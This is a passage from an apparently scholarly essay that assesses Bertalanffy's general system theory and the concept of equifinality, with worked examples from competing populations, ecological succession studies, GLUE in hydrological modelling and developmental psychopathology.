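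Ryan's account is sympathetic but gets equifinality wrong, describing it as what happens when a system's dynamics "are not state-determined". The one-substance vessel is equifinal, yet the amount of the substance present determines how that amount changes next.

### Whether the shared laws are trivial

When Bertalanffy first presented his theory, some listeners told him that his isomorphisms were trivial. They argued that mathematics applies to all sorts of things, just as 2 + 2 = 4 holds for apples, dollars and galaxies, and that this was no basis for a new science.

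His own derivation strengthens this objection. When Q is small, the first term of the series outweighs the rest (unless a₁ is zero), so almost any process of this kind looks exponential at first, as the table illustrates. Only a few equations are simple, and they must describe a great many things that grow, so we should expect the same equations to recur even among things that have nothing else in common.

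Von Bertalanffy replied that exponential growth was only an illustration. The real task, he said, concerned large but limited numbers of interacting elements, and much of the mathematics for this did not yet exist. This is a reasonable answer about the programme's ambitions, but it means that exponential growth no longer counts as evidence that the programme will succeed.

He also compared isomorphism to the law of gravitation, which applies to an apple, the planets and the tides, although these have little else in common. The comparison is misleading because gravity is the same force in all three cases, with the same constant. Measuring that constant in a laboratory therefore helps us calculate the mass of the Sun, but measuring how fast bacteria divide gives us no information about how fast geneticists publish.

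A better defence is that very general assumptions can still have surprising consequences. Suppose a quantity changes continuously and its rate of change depends only on its present value. It then cannot oscillate, because to rise through 50 and later fall through 50, it would need a positive rate and a negative rate at the same value. So if a population rises and falls repeatedly, its rate of change must also depend on something else, such as its food supply, the ages of its members or the season. The same reasoning applies to prices and chemicals, and it gives scientists something definite to look for.

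Boulding (1956), in *General Systems Theory—The Skeleton of Science*, conceded more readily than Bertalanffy that "we always pay for generality by sacrificing content", and wrote that a theory of practically everything would have almost no content. He thought each purpose has its own best level of generality, somewhere between a bare particular fact and an empty universal statement.

Competition between species illustrates this trade-off. Bertalanffy took from Volterra's work the principle that competition for the same resources eventually exterminates the species with the smaller capacity for growth, and suggested that it might apply to societies too. In suitable units, let two competing populations change at the rates

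dx/dt = x(100 − x − cy)

dy/dt = y(80 − y − cx)

where c measures how strongly each holds back the other, compared with how strongly it holds back itself. The second population has the smaller capacity for growth. If both are present at the start, the outcomes are:

| c | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both survive, with x at 80 and y at 40 |
| 1 | The second dies out and the first reaches 100 |
| 2 | Either can eliminate the other, depending on their starting numbers |

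The principle holds at c = 1, which corresponds to two species living on a single shared resource. At c = 0.5 the weaker competitor survives, and at c = 2 it can win if it starts far enough ahead. The equations are useful because they show that anyone applying the principle to firms or states needs to measure c by studying them.

The charge of triviality therefore holds against the argument that things must be alike because they share an equation, but not against results that have explicit assumptions and a conclusion that could have been different.

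### A definition that excludes almost nothing

If everything is a system, we learn nothing about something by calling it a system. Ryan raises this objection to the common definition of a system as a set of entities with relations between them. The opposite of a system would then be a heap, a set of entities with no relations at all. But we can always find some logical relation between any two things, so almost everything larger than an electron would count as a system.

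Bertalanffy's mathematical chapter gives a somewhat stricter definition. Elements interact if their behavior in one set of relations differs from their behavior in another. His example is three electrical conductors, each with its own charge. If wires connect them, the charge on each depends on the whole arrangement, so they form a system. By this definition, whether something is a system depends partly on what we ask about it. A pile of bricks is a mere sum if we ask what it weighs, because each brick weighs the same in or out of the pile, but it is a system if we ask which bricks will fall when someone pulls one out.

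A definition also isn't a hypothesis, so it doesn't need to be refutable. Thermodynamics isn't empty just because nearly everything has a temperature. Bertalanffy acknowledged that his definition of a system looked too vague to teach us much, but answered that important properties follow once we add more specific conditions.

Some of the claims made with those conditions could clearly turn out to be false. Schlögl's reaction, for example, refutes the claim that open systems which attain a steady state must show equifinality. A theory that makes such a definite claim is falsifiable, even if its first general conclusion needed more conditions than Bertalanffy gave it.

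The principles that Bertalanffy stated only in words are more vulnerable. One is progressive mechanization, the gradual fixing of a system's parts in specialized roles. The recovery of McCance's older rats seemed to contradict it, unless the fixing happens in an early critical period. But the principle no longer predicts anything if its defenders can choose whatever age fits the data.

Boulding's "Iron Laws" of organization have a similar weakness. According to one of them, the fewer competing organizations there are, the more unstable their relations become and the greater the danger of conflict. Bertalanffy applied it to the two political blocs of the Cold War, and warned that such conflicts become devastating enough to destroy both sides. Researchers could test the law only after deciding what counts as a competitor and how to measure instability.

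### Explanation in principle

Another objection, aimed directly at equifinality, was that system theory had no explanatory value, since nobody could describe in detail how an egg turns into an animal. Bertalanffy replied that the theory offered what the economist Friedrich Hayek called "explanation in principle". Economists, for example, can explain how a market works without being able to predict the price of a particular share. He thought that such an explanation was better than none, and that it could become a full theory once scientists could supply the values of the parameters.

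This defence works well for economics but less well for equifinality in embryos. An explanation in principle should at least help us understand why something happens in one case and not in another. A simple model of supply and demand, for instance, can explain why a price ceiling causes a shortage only when it is below the market price. Half of a young sea-urchin embryo can become a whole larva, whereas a mollusc embryo largely lacks this ability. Both embryos are open systems, so openness cannot explain this difference, which is what a biologist studying regulation would want to understand.

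### Arguments from very large numbers

The philosopher and mathematician David Berlinski attacked systems theorists' use of mathematics in *On Systems Analysis* (1976). In *General Systems Theory*, a critical page in his online notebooks, Shalizi (1997) at first recommended the book but later became unsure. He compares its style to fire-bombing. He still thinks Berlinski's criticisms are sometimes fully deserved, but now thinks that at other times Berlinski is unfair or misunderstands the people he criticizes.

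One argument in Bertalanffy's 1968 book deserves this kind of criticism. He considers N points, with an arrow allowed from any point to any other, which gives 2^(N(N−1)) possible arrangements. With 5 points this is more than a million, and with 20 it is about 10¹¹⁴, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Bertalanffy calls numbers of this size "immense" and argues that no machine could work through so many steps. He concludes that even the most general kind of automaton cannot account for regulation after arbitrary disturbances, such as those in Driesch's experiments, because nobody could have foreseen them all.

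This confuses the number of possible disturbances with the number of steps needed to correct one. The one-substance vessel approaches 20 grams from any of infinitely many starting amounts by following a single rule, and a short computer program can imitate it without a list of those amounts. Real development may still be too complicated to simulate in practice, but the number of possible disturbances doesn't show that it is. Bertalanffy's own theory of open systems was the best answer both to this argument and to the similar one he had rejected in Driesch, who assumed that a machine would need a separate provision for every possible fragment of the germ.

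In other passages he was sceptical about borrowed mathematics. He wrote that information theory had been disappointing in psychology and sociology, and that game theory did not seem to have improved political decisions, since the people in power hardly resemble its rational players. He thought a model in ordinary language was better than a mathematical one forced onto the facts, and pointed out that Darwin's theory had enormous influence before anyone expressed it mathematically.

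Bertalanffy also admitted that the equations he used to define systems are usually impossible to solve when they are nonlinear. One can often still learn how a system behaves without a full solution, as the deficiency zero theorem shows. But his most general equations state only that each quantity may depend on all the others, so writing them down for a society achieves very little. Until someone specifies the unknown functions on the right-hand side, we cannot use the equations to predict whether the society will settle down, oscillate or collapse.

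### Who chooses the objective

In the 1960s, politicians began to ask for a "systems approach" to pollution, traffic, crime and city planning. In *The Rise of Systems Theory* (1978), the sociologist Robert Lilienfeld argued that successes in limited areas had led to failures with complex social problems, and that systems theory had become an ideology rather than a set of workable techniques. He thought it encouraged bureaucracy, had authoritarian potential and failed to deal with conflicts between people's values. Ida Hoos had published a critique of systems analysis in public policy six years earlier.

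The strongest part of this charge concerns conflicting values. Bertalanffy describes a systems approach in technology that starts with a given objective. Specialists then compare the alternatives and choose the most efficient. Engineers designing a rocket may be able to agree on an objective. But suppose a new road layout saves 900 commuters ten minutes a day each and costs 100 residents thirty minutes each. Average travel time falls by six minutes, so the layout succeeds if that is the objective, but calculation can't settle whether the residents should accept it. Calling the city a system can hide this question, because it suggests that the city has a purpose of its own.

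Bertalanffy shared much of the critics' worry. In the foreword to his book he warned that systems science could become the ultimate technique for fitting people into what Lewis Mumford called the "mega-machine". He complained that the designers of large systems treat people as the unreliable component, to be replaced by hardware or made as predictable as machines. He also denied that scientific control of society leads to Utopia, since modern dictatorships had used psychology very effectively. He said the ultimate precept of a theory of organization was that society must not swallow the individual.

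But this precept doesn't follow from Bertalanffy's equations. His closest argument for it is that specialization makes a system less able to recover when it loses a part, so a society of narrowly trained people might be fragile. This gives an administrator a reason to train people more broadly or keep some in reserve, but not to respect them as individuals. His concern for the individual was sincere, as far as one can tell from the book, but he brought it to the theory from outside.

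His language could also make social arrangements seem natural. He described centralization as a principle that organisms and societies share, and wrote that a social structure must group itself around certain individuals to be distinct from other structures. In his mathematics, a "leading part" is an element whose coefficients are large in the other elements' equations. A president with a large coefficient has a great deal of influence, but we can't infer from the coefficient whether that influence is inevitable or good.

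Some people in the systems movement took the problem seriously. Ryan cites C. West Churchman, who wrote on management and asked how we can improve a large system without understanding the whole of it, and, if we can't, how anyone could understand the whole. Werner Ulrich, a student of Churchman's, concluded that planners never know everything and must learn to deal critically with that fact, which is close to what Lilienfeld wanted from systems thinkers.

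In *Quo Vadis, Systems Thought?*, Huchingson reports that many people see systems theory as an abstract programme for an elite of experts to administer. He thinks a more open and organic model of human systems could counter the resistance this view creates, and he finds it ironic that systems thought can accommodate both pictures. That flexibility weakens both the accusation that the theory is authoritarian by nature and the claim that it protects the individual.

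### Vienna under National Socialism

Bertalanffy's own career shows how easily the language of wholeness can serve different politics. He was in the United States when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. His biographer David Pouvreau has documented that Bertalanffy tried unsuccessfully to stay, then returned to Vienna that autumn and soon joined the Nazi Party. The University of Vienna promoted him to professor in 1940. During the war he linked his organismic biology to Nazi ideology, particularly the *Führerprinzip*, the principle that authority belongs to a leader whom everyone below must obey. After the war he had difficulty with denazification, and he left Austria in 1948.

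A decade after the war, he warned that treating a nation as an organism would provide the foundation for a totalitarian state, in which a person counts for no more than a cell. He may have changed his mind, or he may have written the wartime passages to advance his career. His later statements alone are not enough to show which is true, and neither explanation excuses what he did.

None of this affects whether his scientific claims are true. His argument that a conserved total prevents a closed system from being equifinal in all its elements is still sound, and his claim about open systems with several steady states is still wrong. The history does bear on the claim that seeing nature as organized wholes leads to a humane politics. Bertalanffy saw nature this way throughout, and he used the view to support first the leadership principle and later the individual.

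### What remains of the programme

Shalizi writes, on a page he last revised in April 2025, that general system theory seems to have become extinct, although some survivors have tried to attach it to the study of complexity. He found many interesting articles in the early volumes of *General Systems*, especially Ashby's, but "nothing remotely resembling a general theory of systems". In 2024 he added that one should separate several things that went by similar names in the 1960s and 1970s. They include the mathematics of control and signals, the engineering of large projects for NASA and the Pentagon, the attempts of people with that training to solve social problems, and the loose philosophizing that had originally annoyed him. This correction is helpful because we shouldn't judge the mathematics of control by a failed city plan, or the philosophy by a successful rocket.

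The society of 1954 still exists as the International Society for the Systems Sciences. Drack and Pouvreau call Bertalanffy's project "general systemology" and treat it as a common framework in which cybernetic and organismic approaches complement each other. Rubin and colleagues, in their history of organizational closure published in 2026, return to his early work on equifinality and connect it with the modern idea of an attractor. Both groups try to recover his concepts rather than find the general laws he wanted.

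Laws of roughly that kind do exist in parts of systems biology, which Ryan counts among the areas the systems approach opened up. The deficiency zero theorem applies to any network that meets its conditions, whatever the substances are. Results on perfect adaptation likewise identify a structure, integral feedback, that very different molecules can form. Such research continues, as in Si and Tang's 2026 test for when conserved totals prevent a substance from having a robust concentration. Much of the underlying mathematics came from chemical engineering and control theory, so Bertalanffy deserves more credit for asking the question than for answering it.

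Network theory offers another example. Bertalanffy had listed graph theory, the mathematics of points and the links between them, among the promising approaches to systems. Suppose that links join the points of a very large network at random. If each point has fewer than one link on average, the network consists of small separate pieces. Above an average of one, a single connected piece appears that contains a substantial share of the points, about 58 per cent at an average of 1.5 links and about 80 per cent at an average of 2. This is true whether the points are people, computers or proteins, but only if the links are random. Friendships are not random, since two friends of the same person are likely to know each other. As with the competing species, a sociologist can learn from the general result what to find out about friendships before using it.

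## Ecological succession as a test case

Ecological succession is the change in the plants and animals of a place after a disturbance, as when grasses, then shrubs and finally trees take over an abandoned field. In 1916 the American botanist Frederic Clements proposed that succession has only one outcome in each climate. Bare rock, burnt woodland and a pond full of silt start with different soils and species, but in his theory they all end up with the same vegetation, which he called the climax. According to the University of Leeds summary, the theory holds only if enough time passes and nothing interferes.

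According to Drury (1998), Clements thought succession happens because the species at each stage change their surroundings in ways that suit their successors and harm themselves. Reeds in a pond, for example, trap silt until the ground is too dry for reeds but dry enough for trees. Clements regarded the effects of fire, storms and people as temporary departures from the climax.

This is a claim of equifinality, in which the climate is the parameter and the climax is the final state. The system is open, since plants take in carbon dioxide and water, and seeds and animals arrive from elsewhere. The climax is a steady state rather than an equilibrium, because the forest persists as its trees die and are replaced.

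### A forest is not an organism

Clements can't have taken the idea from von Bertalanffy, who was still at school in 1916. Von Bertalanffy credits a 1953 paper by the ecologist Robert Whittaker with describing succession in terms of open systems and equifinality. According to von Bertalanffy, Whittaker thought that a climax depends even less on its starting point than an organism does.

Bertalanffy extended his open-system model to ecology, but he dismissed the comparison of a forest with an organism as a mere analogy, and considered analogies "scientifically worthless". He pointed to the obvious difference between the unity of an organism and the looseness of a plant association. His two positions are compatible. Clements thought of a plant community as a kind of organism, but a forest, like a bath, can be equifinal without being one.

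The analogy between succession and embryonic development is loose, and the difference matters. Half of a divided sea-urchin embryo has all the hereditary material it needs, because its cells carry a complete set of genes. A cleared field may contain no seeds of the climax species and has to receive them from outside. This inflow of seeds can differ between two fields in the same climate.

### Three objections to a single climax

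Henry Gleason objected in 1926 that plant species behave individually. Each grows wherever its seeds happen to arrive and conditions suit it, so a community is only the set of species that share a place at the time. If he was right, two old forests can share some species and differ in others, and ecologists have to decide how similar the forests must be to count as the same final state.

In *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms*, Tansley (1935) replied to three articles by the ecologist John Phillips that supported Clements's ideas. Tansley called the articles useful but open to "attack at almost every point". He thought one climate could have several climaxes, because unusual soil, regular fires or grazing animals can each maintain a different stable vegetation.

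Whether this refutes equifinality depends on how we classify the soil. If soil is a parameter, sites with different soils are different systems, and equifinality doesn't imply that they will reach the same state. But for Clements soil was part of the state, because he thought that plants make their own soil and that poor and rich soils would eventually become alike.

The sand dunes of Lake Michigan show why this is hard to settle. According to AccessScience, succession there can follow different paths, depending partly on initial conditions. Black oak woodland seems to be stable on the dunes. The oaks tolerate dry, poor soil and help keep it poor, because their fallen leaves return few nutrients. Since the soil and the trees affect each other, the soil is part of the system, but it may change so slowly that an ecologist can treat it as fixed.

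Whittaker's 1953 paper went further than Tansley's. He saw the climax as a pattern of populations that varies continuously with moisture, temperature and other conditions, so climaxes blend into one another across a hillside. He criticized the idea of a single climax but also gave succession as an example of equifinality. The two views are compatible because a place can reach the same vegetation from many starting points even if the next valley reaches a different one. Whittaker's version is closer to Bertalanffy's definition, which requires the same final state only where the parameters are the same.

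### Following forests as they regrow

The obvious test is to follow plots in one region over time and see whether they become more alike. *Successional dynamics in Neotropical forests are as uncertain as they are predictable* (Norden, Angarita and colleagues, 2015) applies this test to repeated surveys at seven sites in tropical America, which tracked stem density, species density and basal area (the total cross-section of the tree trunks). *Ecological succession and ecosystem services* (Norden, 2016) lists 80 plots and transects in Costa Rica, Brazil, Mexico and Nicaragua that researchers had followed for 3 to more than 25 years.

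Plots at the same site changed in very different ways, even after the team allowed for earlier land use, environment and initial conditions. Factors peculiar to each plot explained far more than forest age did. The team also built models with a predictable part and a random part. For certain attributes, the best model at each site could reproduce the full range of histories only when the two parts were about equally large.

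This is strong evidence against a fixed sequence of stages, but weaker evidence against equifinality, which allows different routes to the same end. Most of the plots were young when the surveys began, and 25 years is a short time for a forest.

Two cases in Norden's slides suggest when forests do and do not converge. In Costa Rica, she infers where young, intermediate and mature forests are heading from their seedlings and saplings. She calls the region a "best case scenario" for recovery. It has remnants of old forest nearby, many species that grow almost anywhere, and plenty of seed dispersal.

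In Brazil, the outcome depended on fire. Where people had cleared the forest without burning it, *Cecropia* trees took over first, but few young *Cecropia* grew up to replace them, so other species could follow. *Vismia* trees took over where people had burnt the land, and they replaced themselves. Norden describes this as arrested succession. It could be a second final state or a very long delay, and a survey of about ten years is too short to distinguish the two.

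The latest evidence seems at first more favourable to Clements. For *Start, speed, and direction of secondary forest succession*, Matsuo, Hordijk and colleagues (2026) set up 122 plots on recently abandoned farmland in Ghana, Mexico and Australia, with a dry and a wet forest in each country. Between 2020 and 2025, they measured every tree and shrub at least 1 centimetre thick once a year for up to five years. They calculated 12 attributes for each plot, including biomass, number of species and wood density, and combined them into a map with two axes that captured about half the variation. They could then describe each plot by its starting position on the map and the direction and speed of its movement.

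At five of the six sites, the plots moved in fairly consistent directions, mainly towards larger trees and more species. The exception was the Australian wet forest, where competition from grasses and ferns may have stalled some plots. Of the 87 plots in a combined analysis, 93 per cent scored high on direction and 87 per cent scored low on speed.

But plots moving in the same direction converge only if those further behind change faster, just as the emptier vessel fills faster in Bertalanffy's one-substance example. Matsuo and colleagues found no significant relation between where a plot started and how fast it changed, so the plots' first five years show no sign of convergence. They leave open whether the plots will converge on old forest later or continue along different paths.

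### Who arrives first

Even with the same climate, soil and supply of seeds, the order in which species arrive can affect the outcome. Ecologists call this a priority effect. The earlier model of two competing populations, in which c measures how strongly each holds back the other, shows how it can happen.

Suppose the first species has reached its limit of 100 when a few members of the second arrive. The second species then grows at a rate of 80 − 100c per member. If the second species has instead reached its limit of 80 before a few members of the first arrive, the first grows at a rate of 100 − 80c per member.

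| c | Second species arriving late | First species arriving late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +30 | +60 |
| 2 | −120 | −60 |

When c is 0.5, the species that arrives second can establish itself, and the two species reach the same mixture regardless of the order in which they arrived. When c is 2, the second species dies out, so the final community depends on which species arrived first, even though the parameters are identical.

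*Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) describes cases of both kinds. In one experiment, the starting ratio of floating to submerged water plants affected which type excluded the other. In other experiments, researchers introduced species in different orders or at different rates. Two teams, each using only three species, found more than one stable community, while another team using seven species found just one.

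Such experiments need to test whether the missing species could still join the community. If a species is absent only because its seeds have not arrived, the community is unfinished. Schröder and colleagues therefore count a community as stable only if it persists and resists invasion by every species in the surrounding region.

### Thirty-five experiments

Ecosystems with more than one final state are multistable, like the bacteria with two levels of gene activity. Ecologists usually call these states alternative stable states, and Beisner (2003) traces part of the dispute about the evidence to two different uses of the term. Some ecologists mean that a community can settle into different states in a constant environment. Others focus mainly on how a changing environment pushes an ecosystem from one state to another. Only a constant environment allows a direct test of equifinality.

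Observations alone rarely show whether an ecosystem has more than one stable state. A lake that suddenly turns murky may have two stable states, or it may have a single state that responds sharply to pollution. Schröder and colleagues therefore reviewed only experiments, of which they found 35. They counted a state as stable only if it lasted long enough for every individual present at the start to be replaced. In practice, they used the lifespan of the longest-lived species in the experiment as the minimum.

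| What the experiment tested | More than one state | Only one state | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a condition, then reversing the change | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recovery after a disturbance | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Different starting communities | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Chance divergence of identical copies | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 14 |

The third row is closest to Bertalanffy's definition, and equifinality failed in six of its eight conclusive experiments. This does not mean that equifinality fails in three-quarters of ecosystems, because researchers are more likely to run such an experiment where they already suspect two states. Most of the experiments that found more than one state were also done in laboratories, where ten of the 12 conclusive experiments did so, compared with three of the nine in the field.

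Schröder and colleagues consider several explanations for this difference. A few species in a bottle may not behave like a natural community, or storms and changing weather may prevent separate states from becoming established outdoors. Separate states may also be harder to detect in the field. The researchers' data are not enough to show which of these explanations are right.

In one field case, geese had heavily grazed an Arctic salt marsh. The vegetation did not recover after the grazing stopped, probably because plants there need other plants around them to keep the soil in good condition. But none of the marine experiments found a second stable state. On rocky shores, the ecologist Robert Paine removed starfish, which let mussels grow too large for the starfish to eat. The large mussels survived when the starfish returned. Schröder and colleagues regard this as a temporary state rather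 than a second stable one, because the starfish prevent young mussels from replacing the large ones when they die.

Their definition of a stable state is also broader than Bertalanffy's. In five of the 13 positive experiments, at least one of the states was a cycle, which his definition excludes.

### Different species, similar traits

*Species divergence and trait convergence in experimental plant community assembly* (2005), by Tadashi Fukami's team, reports a more complicated result from an experiment on former farmland in the Netherlands. The researchers gave plots different initial sets of plants and then let other species colonize them naturally. After nine years, the plots still contained different species, but the traits of those species had become much more alike across plots. The team concluded that community assembly was predictable at the level of traits but depended on history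 at the level of species.

Suppose a field has room for tall plants on 60 per cent of its area and short plants on the rest, and several species of each kind would do equally well. One plot might have tall species A and short species C, and another tall species B and short species D. If tall plants reach 80 centimetres and short ones 20, both plots have an average height of 56 centimetres, although they have no species in common. The plots are equifinal in average height but not in species, just as a flask can be equifinal in one substance and not in another.

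However, averages can look similar by chance. In a region with 500 tree species whose heights average 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, two plots that each receive 25 species at random will share only one or two on average. Their mean heights will still typically differ by only about a metre. Fukami's team considered this kind of explanation and found that neither chance among equivalent species nor limited seed dispersal could account for the whole result.

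Other studies disagree about how general the result is. *Functional recovery of secondary tropical forests* (Poorter, 2021) compared seven plant traits in 1,016 plots at 30 sites and found that the communities' trait values converged as the forests aged. *Multidimensional Recovery of Young Secondary Forests in Human‐Modified Tropical Landscapes* (2026) found that forest structure and diversity increased consistently over time, while the mix of traits varied more with forest type. In *Stochastic assembly in a subtropical forest chronosequence*, chance seemed to dominate changes in traits as well as in species.

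### How long to wait

Species composition is also slow to recover. Rozendaal (2019) used data on more than 183,000 trees in 1,630 plots across tropical America and found that, after 20 years, regrowing forests had recovered about 80 per cent of the number of species in old forest but only 34 per cent of its species composition. Whether the forests seem almost back to normal therefore depends on whether an ecologist counts the species or identifies them.

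Even a century may be too short for a forest's species composition to recover. *Incomplete recovery of tree community composition and rare species after 120 years* compared forests in Panama that had been regrowing for about 40, 60, 90 and 120 years, with two plots of each age. The species in the oldest plots still did not match those of old-growth forest. In southern Brazil, *Spatial and temporal structure of diversity and demographic dynamics* found that structure recovered faster than species composition. It also found that species varied more from place to place in older stands than in younger ones, although convergence on a single climax should have made the older stands more alike.

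Many of these studies assume much of what a test of equifinality is supposed to establish. Nobody has watched a tropical forest regrow for 120 years, so researchers compare plots of different ages and treat them as stages in the history of one forest. This method, known as a chronosequence, assumes that the old plots once resembled the young ones and that the young ones will follow the same course. Repeated surveys of the same plots avoid this assumption but cover much shorter periods.

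Schröder and colleagues' standard would require a test on a forest to outlast its longest-lived trees, which can take centuries. Nine years may also be too short to outlast every perennial plant in a Dutch field, so the differences in species there could still disappear. Fires, storms and clearing keep restarting succession, and the climate that was supposed to determine the climax is changing within the lifetime of a tree. A forest could therefore be equifinal under a constant climate but never reach the final state.

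## How the word changed meaning in other fields

Ecologists who ask whether two abandoned fields will grow the same forest still use "equifinality" much as Bertalanffy did. In other disciplines, the word came to describe cases where several models fit a river equally well, different histories can lead to the same illness, or firms with different structures do equally well. Some people who use it in these ways still cite his claim about open systems, although their arguments don't depend on it.

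### From landforms to models of rivers

*Geomorphology and general systems theory* (Chorley, 1962) connected Bertalanffy's programme with the study of landforms. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) explains that equifinality in that field means that similar landforms may result from quite different processes and histories. Geomorphologists can see only the end state, such as the shape of a hill or valley, and have to work out what the earlier landscape was and how ice, water or wind changed it.

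Equifinality in Bertalanffy's sense can make a system's past harder to recover, even though convergence makes its future easier to predict. After ten hours, the two vessels that started 50 grams apart differed by only 0.3 grams, so nobody could tell which was which with a scale accurate to one gram.

But course notes from the University of Regina's *Geography 423 Advanced Geomorphology* suggest that landforms may only seem alike because geomorphologists describe them loosely, and that more precise measurement may reveal distinct forms that match distinct processes. Drumlins, the smooth, elongated hills that glaciers leave behind, are a disputed case because hills of similar shape can contain different materials.

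Keith Beven, a hydrologist at Lancaster University, applied the word "equifinality" to models in 1993. Hydrologists use models to calculate a river's flow from rainfall, and Beven found that many models, or many sets of parameter values in one model, fit the measured flows about equally well. In this usage, the start is a choice of equations and parameter values, the route is the set of processes the model simulates, and the end is an acceptable match with the data. The parameters vary, whereas Bertalanffy held them fixed and varied the initial state.

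This kind of equifinality concerns what the modeller knows about the river. In Beven's words, "the ambiguity lies not in the system itself", but in deciding between representations of it. The sturgeon's growth record was an example, since the fish had only one growth history, but two curves with different final lengths fitted the record about equally well.

### How GLUE works

*The future of distributed models* (Beven and Binley, 1992) introduced Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE), a method for working with many acceptable models at once. Geophysicists had already done something similar. Beven describes a 1968 study in which Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior and compared them with the Earth's mass, its natural vibrations and the travel times of earthquake waves. Six models passed every test, which the standard model of the time did not, and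 Press then rejected three of the six as implausible.

Take a very simple model of a river. The soil absorbs the first s millimetres of rain in a storm, and a fraction c of the rest reaches the river:

runoff = c × (rain − s)

Runoff here is a depth of water spread over the whole area that drains into the river. Suppose a 30-millimetre storm produced 7 millimetres of runoff and a 50-millimetre storm produced 17. The modeller wants to know how much runoff a 100-millimetre storm would produce.

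The modeller first chooses a plausible range for c and for s, and draws many pairs of values at random from those ranges. The next step is to run the model with each pair and reject any pair whose predictions fall outside set limits, here 4 millimetres either side of each measurement. Each surviving pair gets a score for each storm, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls steadily to 0 at the limits. Multiplying the two scores gives the pair's weight. Five of the draws might look like this, with runoff in millimetres:

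| c | s | 30 mm storm | 50 mm storm | Share of weight | 100 mm storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 9 | Rejected | – |
| 0.3 | 0 | 9 | 15 | 17% | 30 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 16 | 39% | 36 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 6 | 18 | 39% | 48 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 4 | 20 | 4% | 60 |

The third and fourth pairs fit the data equally well, but in one the soil absorbs twice as much rain as in the other. The weighted average prediction for the large storm is 41 millimetres, with a range from 30 to 60. A real application would use thousands of draws or more.

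Traditional calibration would select only the best pair, c = 0.5 and s = 16, which reproduces both measurements exactly and predicts 42 millimetres. This is close to GLUE's average, but it doesn't show that pairs predicting 30 or 60 millimetres were also acceptable. Unlike convergence in Bertalanffy's vessel, this kind of equifinality makes prediction harder.

If the 100-millimetre storm then produces 47 millimetres of runoff, only the pair in the table that predicted 48 stays within the limits, and the pair that was best before is now outside them. Beven reports that the best parameter values generally depend on which period of data the modeller uses.

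More data can therefore reduce this kind of equifinality, but Beven doubts that it will disappear. Even perfect equations would leave several acceptable parameter sets if the rainfall and flow measurements contained errors. He is also disappointed that measurements from many points within a catchment have not helped much. For example, a model may predict the average soil moisture over a square several metres across, while an instrument measures it over a few tens of centimetres, so the two numbers can differ even if both are right.

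### The statistical objection

Mantovan and Todini (2006) called GLUE incoherent. Martina and Mantovan (2007) restate the main charge, that GLUE cannot extract information efficiently from observations.

The charge is easiest to see if the modeller averages the scores instead of multiplying them, which GLUE allows. The pair with c = 0.3 scores 0.5 on each storm and the pair with c = 0.4 scores 0.75, so the first gets two-thirds of the weight of the second. It would still get two-thirds after 200 storms with errors of the same size, so a hundred times as much data would not separate the two pairs any further. If the modeller multiplied the scores, the second pair would outweigh the first by about 3,300 to 1 after 20 storms.

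Formal statistics has a definite rule. If the errors follow a bell curve of constant width and are independent of each other, the likelihood of a parameter set is proportional to

(σ²)^(−T/2)

where σ² is the variance of its errors and T is the number of measurements. With 1,000 daily flows, a parameter set whose error variance is 2 per cent larger than the best one is about 20,000 times less likely. Beven objects that this rules out parameter sets that are very nearly as good as the best, and that it does so because the theory assumes the best model to be correct.

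The factor of 20,000 depends heavily on the assumption that the daily errors are independent. A model that has the soil too dry today will probably have it too dry tomorrow, so tomorrow's error adds little information. If 1,000 daily errors contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, the factor falls to 1.6.

Beven, Smith and Freer (2008), in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, replied that the formal Bayesian method is a special case of GLUE, suitable for modellers willing to make strong assumptions about their errors. They modified the critics' example so that those assumptions no longer held. The Bayesian method still produced well-defined but incorrect parameter values.

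This is a good answer to anyone who takes a narrow range of parameters as a sign of accuracy. But it doesn't show that GLUE's weights are right, and a method flexible enough to include its rival gives little guidance on which version to use. Beven and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose between methods because nobody understands how much information the data contain. Beven had already accepted the formal methods for real-time flood forecasting, where the aim is a good forecast rather than a realistic account of the catchment.

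The river's flow may also fall outside GLUE's range. If the soil fills up during the 100-millimetre storm and nearly all the remaining rain runs off, the river might receive 70 millimetres, which none of the pairs in the table predicted. Beven acknowledges that his limits aren't guaranteed to contain any particular share of future observations.

How many models pass also depends on how strict the modeller is. In one study that Beven cites, every parameter set failed 10 of 13 tests. In another, on algae in a lake, the researchers had to widen their limits by 50 per cent before any version of their simplest model passed. Beven thinks modellers learn more when they have to reject every model, because this exposes a fault in the equations or the data. But they have to have a reason for their limits beyond making sure that some model passes.

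The modelling sense has since returned to the study of landforms. *Exploring equifinality in a landscape evolution model* describes an attempt to measure how often different inputs to such a model produce very similar landscapes. If this is common, researchers will find it hard to reject a false hypothesis about how a landscape formed.

### Many histories, one disorder

Developmental psychopathology is the study of how mental disorders arise over a person's life. *Equifinality and multifinality in developmental psychopathology* (Cicchetti and Rogosch, 1996) uses "equifinality" when people reach the same outcome, whether a disorder or healthy adjustment, from different early circumstances and through different courses of development. It uses "multifinality" when people start on the same path but reach different outcomes. For example, the same bad experience may lead to depression in one child,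 alcoholism in another and no disorder in a third.

Multifinality and equifinality can occur in the same group. Suppose that 100 children in a group of 1,000 suffer neglect. Of these, 30 later become depressed, as do 90 of the other 900. Neglect triples the risk of depression, from 10 per cent to 30 per cent. Yet 70 of the neglected children never become depressed, which is multifinality, and 90 of the 120 who become depressed were never neglected, which is equifinality.

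Both terms therefore apply whenever a risk factor is neither necessary nor sufficient for a disorder. This condition is very weak, and a clinician learns little from knowing only that it is met. It is more useful to know what separates the 30 neglected children who became depressed from the 70 who did not.

Cicchetti and Rogosch seem to have seen this danger. They ask researchers to design studies around the two concepts from the outset, instead of bringing them in only when discussing findings. Such studies would follow individuals and compare fairly uniform subgroups, as well as estimate the average effect of each risk factor. They point out that childhood depression has different implications for later development when the child also has a conduct disorder. They also argue that multifinality does not make prediction hopeless, since some outcomes are much more likely than others. *Taking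 stock to move forward* (2024), a review of the field's prospects, still discusses the two concepts together with the difficulty of predicting how individuals will develop.

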